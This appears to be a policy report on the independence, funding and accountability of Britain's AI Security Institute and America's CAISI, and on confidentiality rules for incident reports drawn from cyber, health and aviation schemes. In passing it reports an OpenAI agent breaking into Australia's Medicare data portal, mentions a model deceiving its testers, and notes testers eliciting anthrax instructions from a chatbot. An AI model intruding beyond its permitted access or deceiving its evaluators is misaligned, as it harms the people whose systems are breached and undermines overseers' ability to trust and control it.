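AISI advises mostly other parts of government and AI developers. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the NCSC and other national security organisations (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A New York Times report in The Indian Express found that AISI keeps much of its research private. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte has described CAISI's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that regulate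 particular industries.

A mandate that names the recipients of a body's reports lets a developer know where its information may go. Without such a mandate, officials can add a recipient informally, as they reportedly did at CAISI in November 2026 when they asked staff to report to a White House office.

AISI's most prominent public warning so far became public because the Prime Minister chose to disclose it. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to release it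 that afternoon. Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned him, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

This is good evidence that an institute inside government can be blunt with the head of government, but weaker evidence that the public would hear an unwelcome warning. Burnham was launching a campaign for international rules on AI, and the letter supported it. If AISI had written that his policy would not work, he could have withheld the letter.

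The obvious remedy is to let the adviser publish its findings after a fixed period, and to require written reasons whenever someone withholds a finding on security grounds. Ministers would lose some control over timing, and companies might share less if they expected it to be published. The right to publish would therefore have to cover the adviser's conclusions but not what companies told it in confidence. The two are hard to separate when a conclusion about one developer rests almost entirely on that developer's confidential information.

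### Assessing an industry while promoting it

CAISI has two roles under Lutnick's phrase "evaluate and enhance": assessing AI and promoting it. Britain separates these roles formally, but less so in practice. When Kyle announced AISI's new name, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and support economic growth. Although the Sovereign AI unit, a different part of government, had made the agreement, a developer whose models AISI tests was also becoming a partner in the government's growth plan.

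Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages data centre construction. A person with both jobs may have to decide how strongly to criticise a company whose investment the government wants. Nothing suggests that Leung was lenient with any developer, and the arrangement had the benefit of giving the Prime Minister direct advice from someone who understood the test results.

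A mandate could forbid the adviser and its senior staff from promoting the industry. The United States did something similar for transport when it separated the NTSB from the agencies whose work the board might have to criticise. With such a ban, the adviser would lose some influence at the centre of government, and developers might find it a less useful contact.

### Three legal bases

AISI's founding document was a policy paper that the Technology Secretary presented to Parliament. Presenting a paper informs Parliament but doesn't require a vote, so the government could set the institute up quickly. A unit like this has no legal existence apart from its ministry.

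An *arm's-length body* has its own management and budget. Ministers set its general direction and mostly leave daily decisions to its head or board. They can often create such a body without new legislation, which also means they can close it. A body has a *statutory footing* when an act of the legislature provides for its existence and sets out its duties.

| | Unit inside a ministry | Arm's-length body without a statute | Body on a statutory footing |
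|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | Ministers | Ministers, usually with more formality | The legislature |
| Who controls its daily work | The ministry | Its own head or board | Depends on the act, usually its own head or board |
| Time needed to set it up | Short | Moderate | Long, because it needs a bill |
| Main weakness | Ministers can redirect it at any time | Its independence rests on custom | Its remit is slow to change |
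| Example | AISI | The DVLA, Britain's driver and vehicle licensing agency | The NTSB |

The categories overlap. CAISI has no statute of its own, but it is a unit inside NIST, which has one. The NCSC likewise relies on GCHQ's act. A statute can also secure an institute's existence without giving it much independence, for example if the statute lets the minister choose the institute's head, set its budget and define its tasks every year.

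The Tony Blair Institute, which wanted Parliament to make AISI independent, suggested that ministers copy the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health and care data in England. The Guardian is statutorily independent of the health department and produces only guidance, while the ICO holds the regulatory powers. The institute proposed almost the same division of labour for AI. The comparison is less helpful on access. The Guardian can write guidance on patient data without access to a company's unreleased products, but much of AISI's work depends on such access.

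The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a government advisory unit on data and AI. The government intended to make it independent but never did, and it later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The paper claims that the lack of independence made the centre less effective, but offers no evidence that independence would have helped, and the centre could have had other problems. The case is still a fair warning that ministers can easily put off a promise of independence while the unit carries on as before.

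### The British promise

In January 2025, the UK government said in reply to a parliamentary committee that it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. It also said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarises the reply.

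By July the emphasis had changed. When asked in Parliament whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention the institute. She could have refused the powers and still repeated the promise of a statutory footing, because the two are different.

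In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* noted that there was still no bill or consultation 20 months after the government first announced its plan to legislate for powerful models. A change of Prime Minister in July did not produce a bill either. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable. Lord Tarassenko instead proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

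On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. The committee said AISI's work relied on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It wanted a new AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI.

A statute establishing AISI would protect it mainly from ministers, who are most likely to want to close an adviser after it has embarrassed them. By then they would probably be reluctant to pass a law protecting it. Ministers could argue that the delay in legislating has done little harm so far. None of them has yet tried to close AISI, which has served under three Prime Ministers and outlasted its original ministry, which no longer existed by October 2026. Its budget is also growing, and a statute that only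 established the institute would not have made any developer hand over a model.

### CAISI's standing and leadership

Some of what a statute is meant to prevent has already happened at CAISI. In spring 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was its director for four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Chris Fall replaced him.

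Officials have good reason to worry about an assessor's ties to a company he will assess. But Burns had already given up his financial interest, and the timing makes his removal look at least partly political. A written conflict-of-interest rule that treated former staff of every developer the same way would have made it much easier to tell whether he was removed over a conflict of interest or for political reasons.

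Members of both parties in Congress want to make CAISI permanent. Obernolte, a Republican, argued in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it is unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". CAISI survived a change of president, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel created by executive order, lost all its members in January 2025.

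Four senators introduced a bill to write CAISI into law on 26 February 2026. A version of the same bill passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June, a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed writing the centre into law with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363, offered $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced it unanimously on 25 June. It was still awaiting further action in July. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

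A law codifying the centre would protect its director only if it also set a fixed term and limited the grounds for dismissal. But a new administration might then have to keep a poor director for years.

Congress would also have to decide the centre's purpose, and officials' views on that can change quickly. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should focus on standards. By July he was stressing "the important work of testing and evaluation". A law based on his January testimony might have left the centre poorly equipped for that work.

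### Money and staff

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget.

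If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Yet the centre had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, so it probably relies quite heavily on experts from other agencies and help from developers. Obernolte thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that figure in an amendment to his own bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

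Budgets affect independence because a government can weaken an adviser by cutting its funding without changing its mandate. Multi-year funding makes this harder, but it commits public money before anyone knows which tests will be worth doing.

The Tony Blair Institute suggested exploring funding from industry, as in many regulated sectors. Voluntary contributions would be a mistake, because a developer could stop paying after an unfavourable assessment. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem but would need legislation. Because there are so few frontier developers, each would also pay enough that it would lobby hard over the rate.

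### How capture could happen

*Capture* means that a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. It can happen without bribery, through a series of reasonable decisions by people who want to keep doing useful work.

AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if one withholds its models, AISI cannot test a large part of the field before release. An AISI manager about to publish a harsh finding therefore has to consider whether the developer will provide its next model.

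This fear would be unlikely to produce false results, but it would affect smaller choices that are hard to judge from outside, such as which tests to run, how to word a summary, and what to leave for a private briefing. When AISI's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, the New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Those reasons were good, but withholding the name also spared the developer some embarrassment.

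Most of the available evidence suggests that AISI has not been seriously captured. The same newspaper reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute's November letter did little to reassure the industry either, though it was about safety techniques in general, and such statements are easier to make than ones about a named company.

One remedy is for the institute to publish a short result for every developer on a fixed timetable, noting when a developer has refused access. A manager who must publish cannot withhold results in exchange for access to the next model, and the developer has less reason to blame the institute. Some developers might refuse to take part on those terms, and the public would learn less from short standard summaries than it does now from AISI's best reports. A legal right of access would remove the institute's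 dependence on developers more directly, but it would make a voluntary relationship compulsory.

Staff also move between the developers and the institutes. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as Prime Minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector.

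People who join the institutes from AI companies bring knowledge that the institutes badly need. Moves from the institutes to the companies may be more worrying, because a tester who expects to apply to a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

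Governments can require staff to sell shares, recuse themselves from work on a former employer, and wait before joining a company they have tested. Selling shares can mean giving up very large gains. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake held throughout might have grown as much as 225-fold, before dilution by later investors.

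Waiting periods deter applicants to the institute, since few researchers will accept a large pay cut and then a year or two away from their field. Barring staff from assessing a former employer's models deters fewer applicants, but it could leave a small team without the person who best understands the model being assessed. It seems reasonable to apply the long waiting periods only to the few people who sign off on findings.

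### AISI's accountability to Parliament

An adviser with more independence from ministers needs someone else to check its work, and in Britain that would mostly be Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

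AISI appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. By then, the committee had been renamed and had begun a new inquiry into AI safety. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of four developers, and finally from AISI and senior officials.

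The delay is weak evidence that AISI was avoiding scrutiny. AISI was dealing with several serious AI incidents and a new government that summer, and poor scheduling could explain the rest of the delay. But the committee needed AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry, and its chair had to write a public letter to get a workable date.

An act establishing AISI could require its director to report to Parliament every year and to appear before the relevant committee within, say, 30 days of a request. Hearings would take up senior staff's time, and the director might publicly reveal something a developer had shared in confidence. The committee could hear the sensitive parts in private, but the public would then have to trust the committee's MPs to question the institute rigorously enough.

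## Rules that keep shared information confidential

When a company shares information with an adviser, the adviser might pass it to a regulator, a court might order the adviser to produce it, or a journalist might ask for it under freedom of information law, which lets anyone request government records. No single rule prevents all three disclosures, so legislators usually combine several.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Where it leaks |
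|---|---|---|---|
| Use limit | Using information for unlisted purposes, above all to punish the company that gave it | The adviser and, in a well-drafted law, later recipients | Regulators can collect the same facts themselves |
| Safe space | Disclosing evidence given to a safety investigator | The investigator and its staff | Court orders and listed exceptions |
| Disclosure exemption | Nothing, but it lets a body refuse requests for records | People making freedom of information requests | Parliament, courts and unofficial leaks |
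| Liability protection | Suing a company for sharing information | Possible claimants | Lawsuits over the incident itself |
| De-identification | Passing on names and identifying details | Whoever prepares the shared version | Clues that point to one company |
| Consent-based sharing | Telling a regulator without the company's permission | The adviser | Promises without legal force, and pressure to consent |

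### Australia's use limit

Since 30 November 2024, Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* has set detailed limits on how information that companies voluntarily give the National Cyber Security Coordinator can be used. The Coordinator leads the government's response to serious cyber incidents. A companion law, the *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024*, sets similar limits for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ. The limits were meant to make businesses more confident about sharing information after an incident, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*.

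The Coordinator may use a company's information to help the company recover, or for listed purposes such as helping other agencies respond, briefing ministers and reducing serious risks to national security. The Coordinator must not use the information to investigate the company or take enforcement action against it for a breach of the law, unless the breach is a crime or concerns the scheme itself.

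The limit on use also applies to whoever receives the information next. The Australian Government's *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* (2026), a guide for companies, gives a hypothetical example in which a telecommunications firm has lost millions of customers' identity documents. The Coordinator briefs the state bodies that issue driving licences, and those bodies may use the briefing only for the permitted purposes. Recipients who are not federal officials risk a civil penalty if they misuse confidential information. The maximum penalty for an individual was about A$20,000 when the Act passed.

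The Act also keeps the information out of most court cases against the company, including negligence claims. Sharing a document with the Coordinator doesn't weaken the company's right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. This second protection is useful because companies often have lawyers commission the forensic report after a break-in, and would otherwise hesitate to show it to anyone.

The exception for crimes is limited, but it still puts companies at risk. Police may use a company's report to investigate the company, although prosecutors cannot use the report as evidence against it. If the report helps police find the same facts elsewhere, prosecutors can use what they find there. The Act protects the "impacted entity", which is usually a company, but does not give its executives the same protection. An executive who fears personal charges therefore has a reason to keep quiet even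 when reporting would benefit the company.

The largest gap in the use limit is deliberate, and the guide describes the limit as "not a 'safe harbour'". Regulators can still use their own powers to ask the company for the same information, and existing duties to report continue. In the guide's example, the telecommunications firm also reports to its regulators, and the use limit doesn't protect the information in those reports. The limit stops the adviser from being the regulator's source, which is probably enough for a near miss that no regulator knows to ask about, but it helps much less after an incident that has been in the news.

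An AI developer would have a further problem, because the use limit for the Coordinator does not cover information that a company volunteers outside the scheme. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this in September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, and that the Coordinator did not hear of it for nine days.

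Even an email to the Coordinator might not have been protected. The Act covers a company on which an incident has a direct or indirect impact. This most naturally describes a victim, and OpenAI's agent carried out the intrusion, though OpenAI could argue that it suffered an indirect impact. A use limit written for AI should expressly cover a developer whose own model caused the incident.

### The safe space for health investigators

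A *safe space* is a legal ban on disclosing the evidence that people give to a safety investigator. The Health and Care Act 2022 established one for the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which has investigated risks to patients in England since October 2023. HSSIB looks for the causes of harm and does not decide who was to blame.

HSSIB can require people to attend interviews and hand over documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. In return, the Act forbids HSSIB and its staff from disclosing what they collect, and a staff member who unlawfully discloses it commits an offence. A nurse who admits a mistake in an interview can expect HSSIB to withhold the interview from the hospital, the nursing regulator and the patient's family. HSSIB publishes its final reports, but courts generally cannot admit them as evidence of anyone's liability.

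A use limit lets information circulate but restricts what people do with it, whereas a safe space mostly stops the information from leaving. A safe space is easier to enforce. If an interview transcript turns up at a regulator, somebody has clearly broken the rule. But if a regulator lawfully reads a company's report under a use limit and opens an inquiry six months later, the company will struggle to prove that the report prompted it.

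The safe space has exceptions. HSSIB may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. The High Court can also order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations, including the chance that future witnesses will say less. The bill had an exception for coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, but Parliament removed it. The hospital keeps its original records, and a patient's lawyer can still seek them there.

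Families have a serious complaint about this arrangement, because investigators may know what staff said about a relative's death but be forbidden to tell the family. The published report answers some of their questions, but they have to trust HSSIB's account of the evidence.

In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from Penny Dash's review of patient safety to move HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes. A safe space could survive the move if the law kept the investigators' files separate. But witnesses would have to trust a barrier between two teams in one organisation, which is harder to observe than one between two organisations.

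A safe space would suit AISI's interviews with a developer's engineers after an incident, but not most test results, because the NCSC and others need those to prepare defences.

### Australia's no-fault review board

The Cyber Incident Review Board applies similar ideas to serious cyber incidents in Australia. The government directory's *Cyber Incident Review Board* entry calls it an "independent advisory body". The board has a statutory basis in the Cyber Security Act, and its first members took office on 1 May 2026. The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* noted that it was modeled on America's Cyber Safety Review Board, which has been disbanded.

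A minister, the Coordinator, an affected company or a Board member can refer an incident for review. The review can begin only after the immediate response has ended and the minister has approved its terms of reference. In its final report, the Board must not apportion blame or help anyone determine liability, but it may include facts from which readers could infer blame.

Only one of the Board's information powers over companies is compulsory:

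- The chair can *ask* any company or public body for information or documents, and they may refuse.
- If a company involved in the incident doesn't hand over a document after such a request, the chair can *order* it to, giving at least 14 days. This power does not apply to government bodies.

The Board cannot compel anyone to answer questions. This limit is important for AI near misses because they may leave no documents. The NTSB and HSSIB can both require testimony.

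A company that ignores the order faces a civil penalty of up to 60 penalty units, the same maximum as for misusing shared information. A large AI developer could easily afford that, even at the higher rate for companies. But a court can also issue an injunction requiring the company to comply, and defying an injunction is far more serious.

The documents have the same protection whether the company volunteered them or the chair demanded them. The Board cannot use them to enforce non-criminal law against the company, and they are inadmissible in most cases against it. A company that refuses the first request therefore gains some time but no extra confidentiality.

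The Board's membership could worry the companies it reviews. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established*, the chair is the global security chief of Telstra, a telecommunications company, and other members work for Boeing Australia and NBN Co, which runs the national broadband network. They know how attacks work in practice, but a Telstra executive might read a rival's internal documents. The problem would be much worse on a similar board for AI staffed by the leading developers, because almost every review would concern a direct competitor. Retired engineers and academics would be safer choices.

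### Freedom of information

An exemption from freedom of information law lets a body refuse to release records but does not forbid their release. According to the Australian government's guide, Parliament amended the Freedom of Information Act 1982 so that nobody can use it to obtain information protected by the use limit.

The NCSC has an especially broad exemption because it is part of GCHQ. According to the NCSC's agreement with the ICO, the exemption also covers information that the NCSC has supplied to the Commissioner. AISI is part of an ordinary ministry and has no such blanket exemption, so it would have to rely on general exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests or national security. Officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure when they apply the commercial interests or national security exemptions, so AISI cannot promise a developer in advance that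 every request for information will fail.

Parliament can get around even a complete exemption. In November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age used them to reconstruct the delays at both OpenAI and the government. ABC News had separately obtained OpenAI's original email. These disclosures helped the public understand a poor response, but they may also lead developers to write less in future reports.

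### Protection from lawsuits

Some laws protect companies from being penalised by a court for sharing information. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from the agency with the same initials) blocks lawsuits against companies for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as a sample of malicious software or the address of an attacking server, if they follow the Act's procedures. They must first remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to the threat. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, exempts the information from freedom of information requests, and stops governments from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

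None of this protects a company from lawsuits over the break-in itself, so customers can still sue if careless security let the attacker in. The definition of a threat indicator would probably cover the methods of a hacker trying to steal an AI model, but it is harder to apply to a model that deceived its testers.

Congress wrote the Act to expire, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A company sharing information after that date would be protected only if Congress renewed the Act again. Temporary protection is a particular problem for information that stays sensitive for years, because the company's lawyers have to consider what a later Congress might do.

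Australia protects some compulsory reports in a similar way. A business above a certain size that pays a ransom to hackers must report the payment within 72 hours, and nobody can sue it for damages for making that report in good faith. The law also limits how the report can be used. Australia's planned AI rules may go further and also protect companies from part of the punishment for the incident itself. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report harms promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

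### Sharing only with consent

Britain's main barrier between an adviser and a regulator is a memorandum between the NCSC and the ICO, which states that the NCSC will not give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping after a cyber incident unless the organisation consents. The NCSC had already made the same promise at its annual conference in 2019, according to Mondaq's *UK Government's National Cyber Security Centre Confirms It Will Not Share Confidential* (2019). Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCA sign collaborative memorandum* reports that the National Crime Agency later made a nearly identical promise.

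The memorandum is only a "statement of intent" and creates no legal obligations, but the Intelligence Services Act 1994 requires GCHQ's director to ensure that the agency discloses information only when necessary for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. According to the memorandum, giving the Commissioner information without consent "may be a breach" of that duty, but a court might find that some disclosures were necessary for GCHQ's functions.

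If the NCSC thinks a victim may be legally required to notify the Commissioner, it reminds the victim to consider its obligations. It doesn't give an opinion on whether the obligation applies, and it won't notify the Commissioner on the victim's behalf. The Commissioner can share information more freely with the NCSC, and can give it anonymised reports, reports about named organisations and the results of security assessments.

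The Commissioner also encourages companies to confide in the NCSC by looking favourably on victims of nationally significant incidents who do so. In the memorandum, the Commissioner commits to consider being more specific about how this might affect fines. To claim that credit, however, a company has to tell the Commissioner that it went to the NCSC, and so reveal the incident. The company therefore gives up some secrecy unless the law already required it to report the incident.

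AISI could make the same promise, but it is not part of GCHQ, so the duty on GCHQ's director would not support it. Without legislation, the promise would depend on government policy and AISI's agreements with individual developers.

### Removing names when there are only five developers

De-identification works well when many similar organisations report similar events. If a confidential reporting scheme for pilots removes the name and flight number from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it. With five frontier developers, a reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing which one filed a report, and a detail that fits only two of them raises the chance to one in two.

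The details that make shared information useful often also identify the product. Pustozerova and colleagues list what a full description of an AI agent may include, such as its permissions, the versions of its tools, its connections to other agents and the outside software it depends on. Engineers at a rival company could recognise a product from a few of these. If the adviser removes them all, other developers may be unable to tell whether their own systems have the same weakness.

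Reporting only totals does not always keep a developer's information confidential. Suppose an adviser reports seven incidents across five developers in a year. A developer that had two of them knows that the other four had five between them. If three of those four have each disclosed that they had one, the remaining developer must have had two. The calculation becomes easier as developers disclose more, so one developer's disclosures can reveal another's incidents.

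The adviser could publish totals covering several years, or include reports from smaller companies and from businesses that use the models. Either would make individual developers harder to identify, but the figures would be less informative about current risk at the frontier. Some findings can be published without these measures. For example, AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, a result that applied to each developer without singling any out.

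### Danger, courts and ministers

An adviser may learn in confidence of an imminent danger. If the danger comes from a significant cyber incident, the Australian Act lets the Coordinator warn other agencies, including regulators, to reduce a serious risk to national security. Those agencies cannot use the warning to punish the company that shared the information for a non-criminal breach.

The Act is poorly suited to dangers that don't involve a cyberattack. Suppose a developer tells the Coordinator that its model designed a dangerous pathogen during an internal test. On a strict reading, the Act lets the Coordinator use a report about a non-cyber incident only to direct the company to other services that might help. The Coordinator could not brief a minister unless the company also gave the information outside the scheme. A government should not simply copy the Act for AI, because Parliament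 wrote it for hacking.

A law for AI advisers should have a narrow exception for serious danger, as the safe space for health investigators does. It could require the director to approve each use personally, disclose only what the recipient needs and tell the company promptly. Some developers would withhold the information that might trigger the exception. That is a real drawback, but if an adviser had to keep quiet about a likely mass-casualty attack, it and its other promises would probably not survive the public reaction.

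These rules give only partial protection in court. A senior Australian official can issue a certificate that excuses the Coordinator and staff from answering a court's questions about protected information, except in a coroner's inquiry. The relevant section does not expressly mention an order to produce documents, so the Coordinator would have to resist one by relying on the general limits on disclosure. The ban on using the information as evidence protects only the company that reported, so a claimant might use the report against a supplier the company blamed in it. The ban also covers only the government's copy, so claimants can still seek the company's own records through the usual court procedures.

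A minister who asks for a named company's data will usually get it. Australia permits the use of shared information to brief ministers about a cyber incident, and the limits on use then bind the minister too. But the Act's specific ban covers investigating and enforcing breaches of the law. A government that blocks a model to prevent future harm may not be alleging any breach, and the Act permits using the information to prevent serious risks to national security from an incident. A minister could therefore argue that a developer's confidential report justified an order like the one that took Anthropic's Fable offline. To close this gap, a law would have to restrict preventive orders as well as punishment, and few governments would agree to ignore a warning of danger because of how they received it.

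A more realistic safeguard would require ministers to request named data in writing, give a reason, and send a copy of the request to an independent reviewer. This would discourage casual requests and create a record that a parliamentary committee could examine, though it would not stop a determined minister.

### What the public loses

Confidentiality most disadvantages people harmed by an incident. The Australian government's guide lists class actions among the cases in which the Coordinator's staff may be excused from giving evidence. Victims can still seek evidence from the company, but they may not know which documents to ask for. Customers also cannot avoid a careless developer if they never learn its name, and outside researchers cannot check whether the adviser interpreted the evidence correctly.

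Splitting a report into public and restricted versions can reduce these losses. Australia's review board publishes its findings and recommendations but removes sensitive information, such as material that would endanger national security or unreasonably reveal commercial secrets. It gives the minister and the Prime Minister a second report containing the removed material and the reasons for each removal. The public learns the main lessons, but the politicians who can check the removals may share the company's interest in avoiding embarrassment.

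Australia's national auditor has made a similar compromise. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* reports that the auditor published less technical detail than in earlier audits, and supplied the rest separately, after the Australian Signals Directorate warned that attackers use public information about weaknesses. Readers could still learn that some agencies were unprepared, the most important finding for holding those agencies to account.

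Delaying disclosure is most useful when the secret is a weakness that somebody can fix. Once a developer has repaired its safeguards or withdrawn the model, an account of how the safeguards failed helps other developers more than attackers, unless other models share the weakness. Delay offers much less protection against lawsuits. Claimants in England usually have six years to sue for negligence, so a promise to wait six months will not reassure a developer that fears legal claims.

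A company's reputation may also recover slowly. The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure External Evaluation Report* openly examines the government's response to a 2024 breach that exposed data on about 12.9 million Australians. MediSecure, a prescriptions company, had entered administration within weeks, so it had little left to lose from the report. A developer still competing for customers would have much more to lose, and might reasonably ask to see a draft and correct errors before publication, as companies can with the review board.

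The adviser can publish some numbers immediately without revealing any company's secrets. The Australian Act already requires an annual count of the Board's reviews and of the times the minister refused to approve one. An AI adviser could also report how often it shared a developer's information without consent, and how many of those cases involved a danger, a court or a minister. If such cases rose from one to twelve in a year, developers and the public would know that confidentiality was weakening without seeing any of the files.

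## Whether advisory bodies can obtain incident reports

American aviation is the longest-running test of whether people will report their mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

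The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to punish most of the pilots who used it. Many pilots distrusted the promise because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation well and had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

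### How a report to NASA protects a pilot

A pilot who has descended below an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name, return it to the pilot, and remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport but cannot order anyone to fix it.

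FAA rules forbid the agency to use the pilot's report in an enforcement case. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot filed within ten days. These protections are more generous than Australia's use limit, under which a regulator can still punish a company after collecting the same facts itself.

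The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and does not suggest that the pilot is unfit to fly, and if the FAA has not found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to investigators with the reporter's name attached.

### What the number of reports shows

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, about twenty times the early rate. The total has passed two million. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

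This is good evidence that a body without enforcement powers can collect a very large number of reports for half a century. It is weaker evidence about why people report. Pilots who have just made a mistake can get protection against a suspended licence by filling in a form, so they have a reason to file even if they trust nobody in government. Air traffic has also grown, filing online is easier than posting a form, and nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. The change from the FAA to NASA wasn't a clean experiment either, because the FAA's own scheme had lasted less than a year.

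Later American schemes suggest that pilots care more about the promise not to punish them than about who receives the report. Many airlines now run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector review reports together. The regulator sees the reports, but it generally takes no enforcement action over an inadvertent violation that it learned about only from a report. Airline staff use these programmes heavily, and many of the reports in NASA's system come through them.

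The aviation record is also hard to apply to AI developers because NASA receives reports mostly from individuals rather than companies. An airline that discovers its own violation can report it directly to the FAA under a separate scheme. The FAA waives the fine if the airline comes forward before the agency finds out, stops the violation and agrees to a lasting fix. The closest parallel in American aviation to a developer reporting on itself is therefore an airline reporting to its regulator rather than to NASA.

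### The railways' close calls

American railways have a similar scheme, and evaluators have studied its effect on safety more directly. The Federal Railroad Administration began piloting its Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 and eventually ran the pilot at four railways. Workers report near misses to an outside body, which removes their names. This body was originally the transport department's statistics bureau and is now NASA. A team of union, management and regulator representatives then studies the reports and recommends fixes. The employer and the regulator agree not to punish a worker for a qualifying event.

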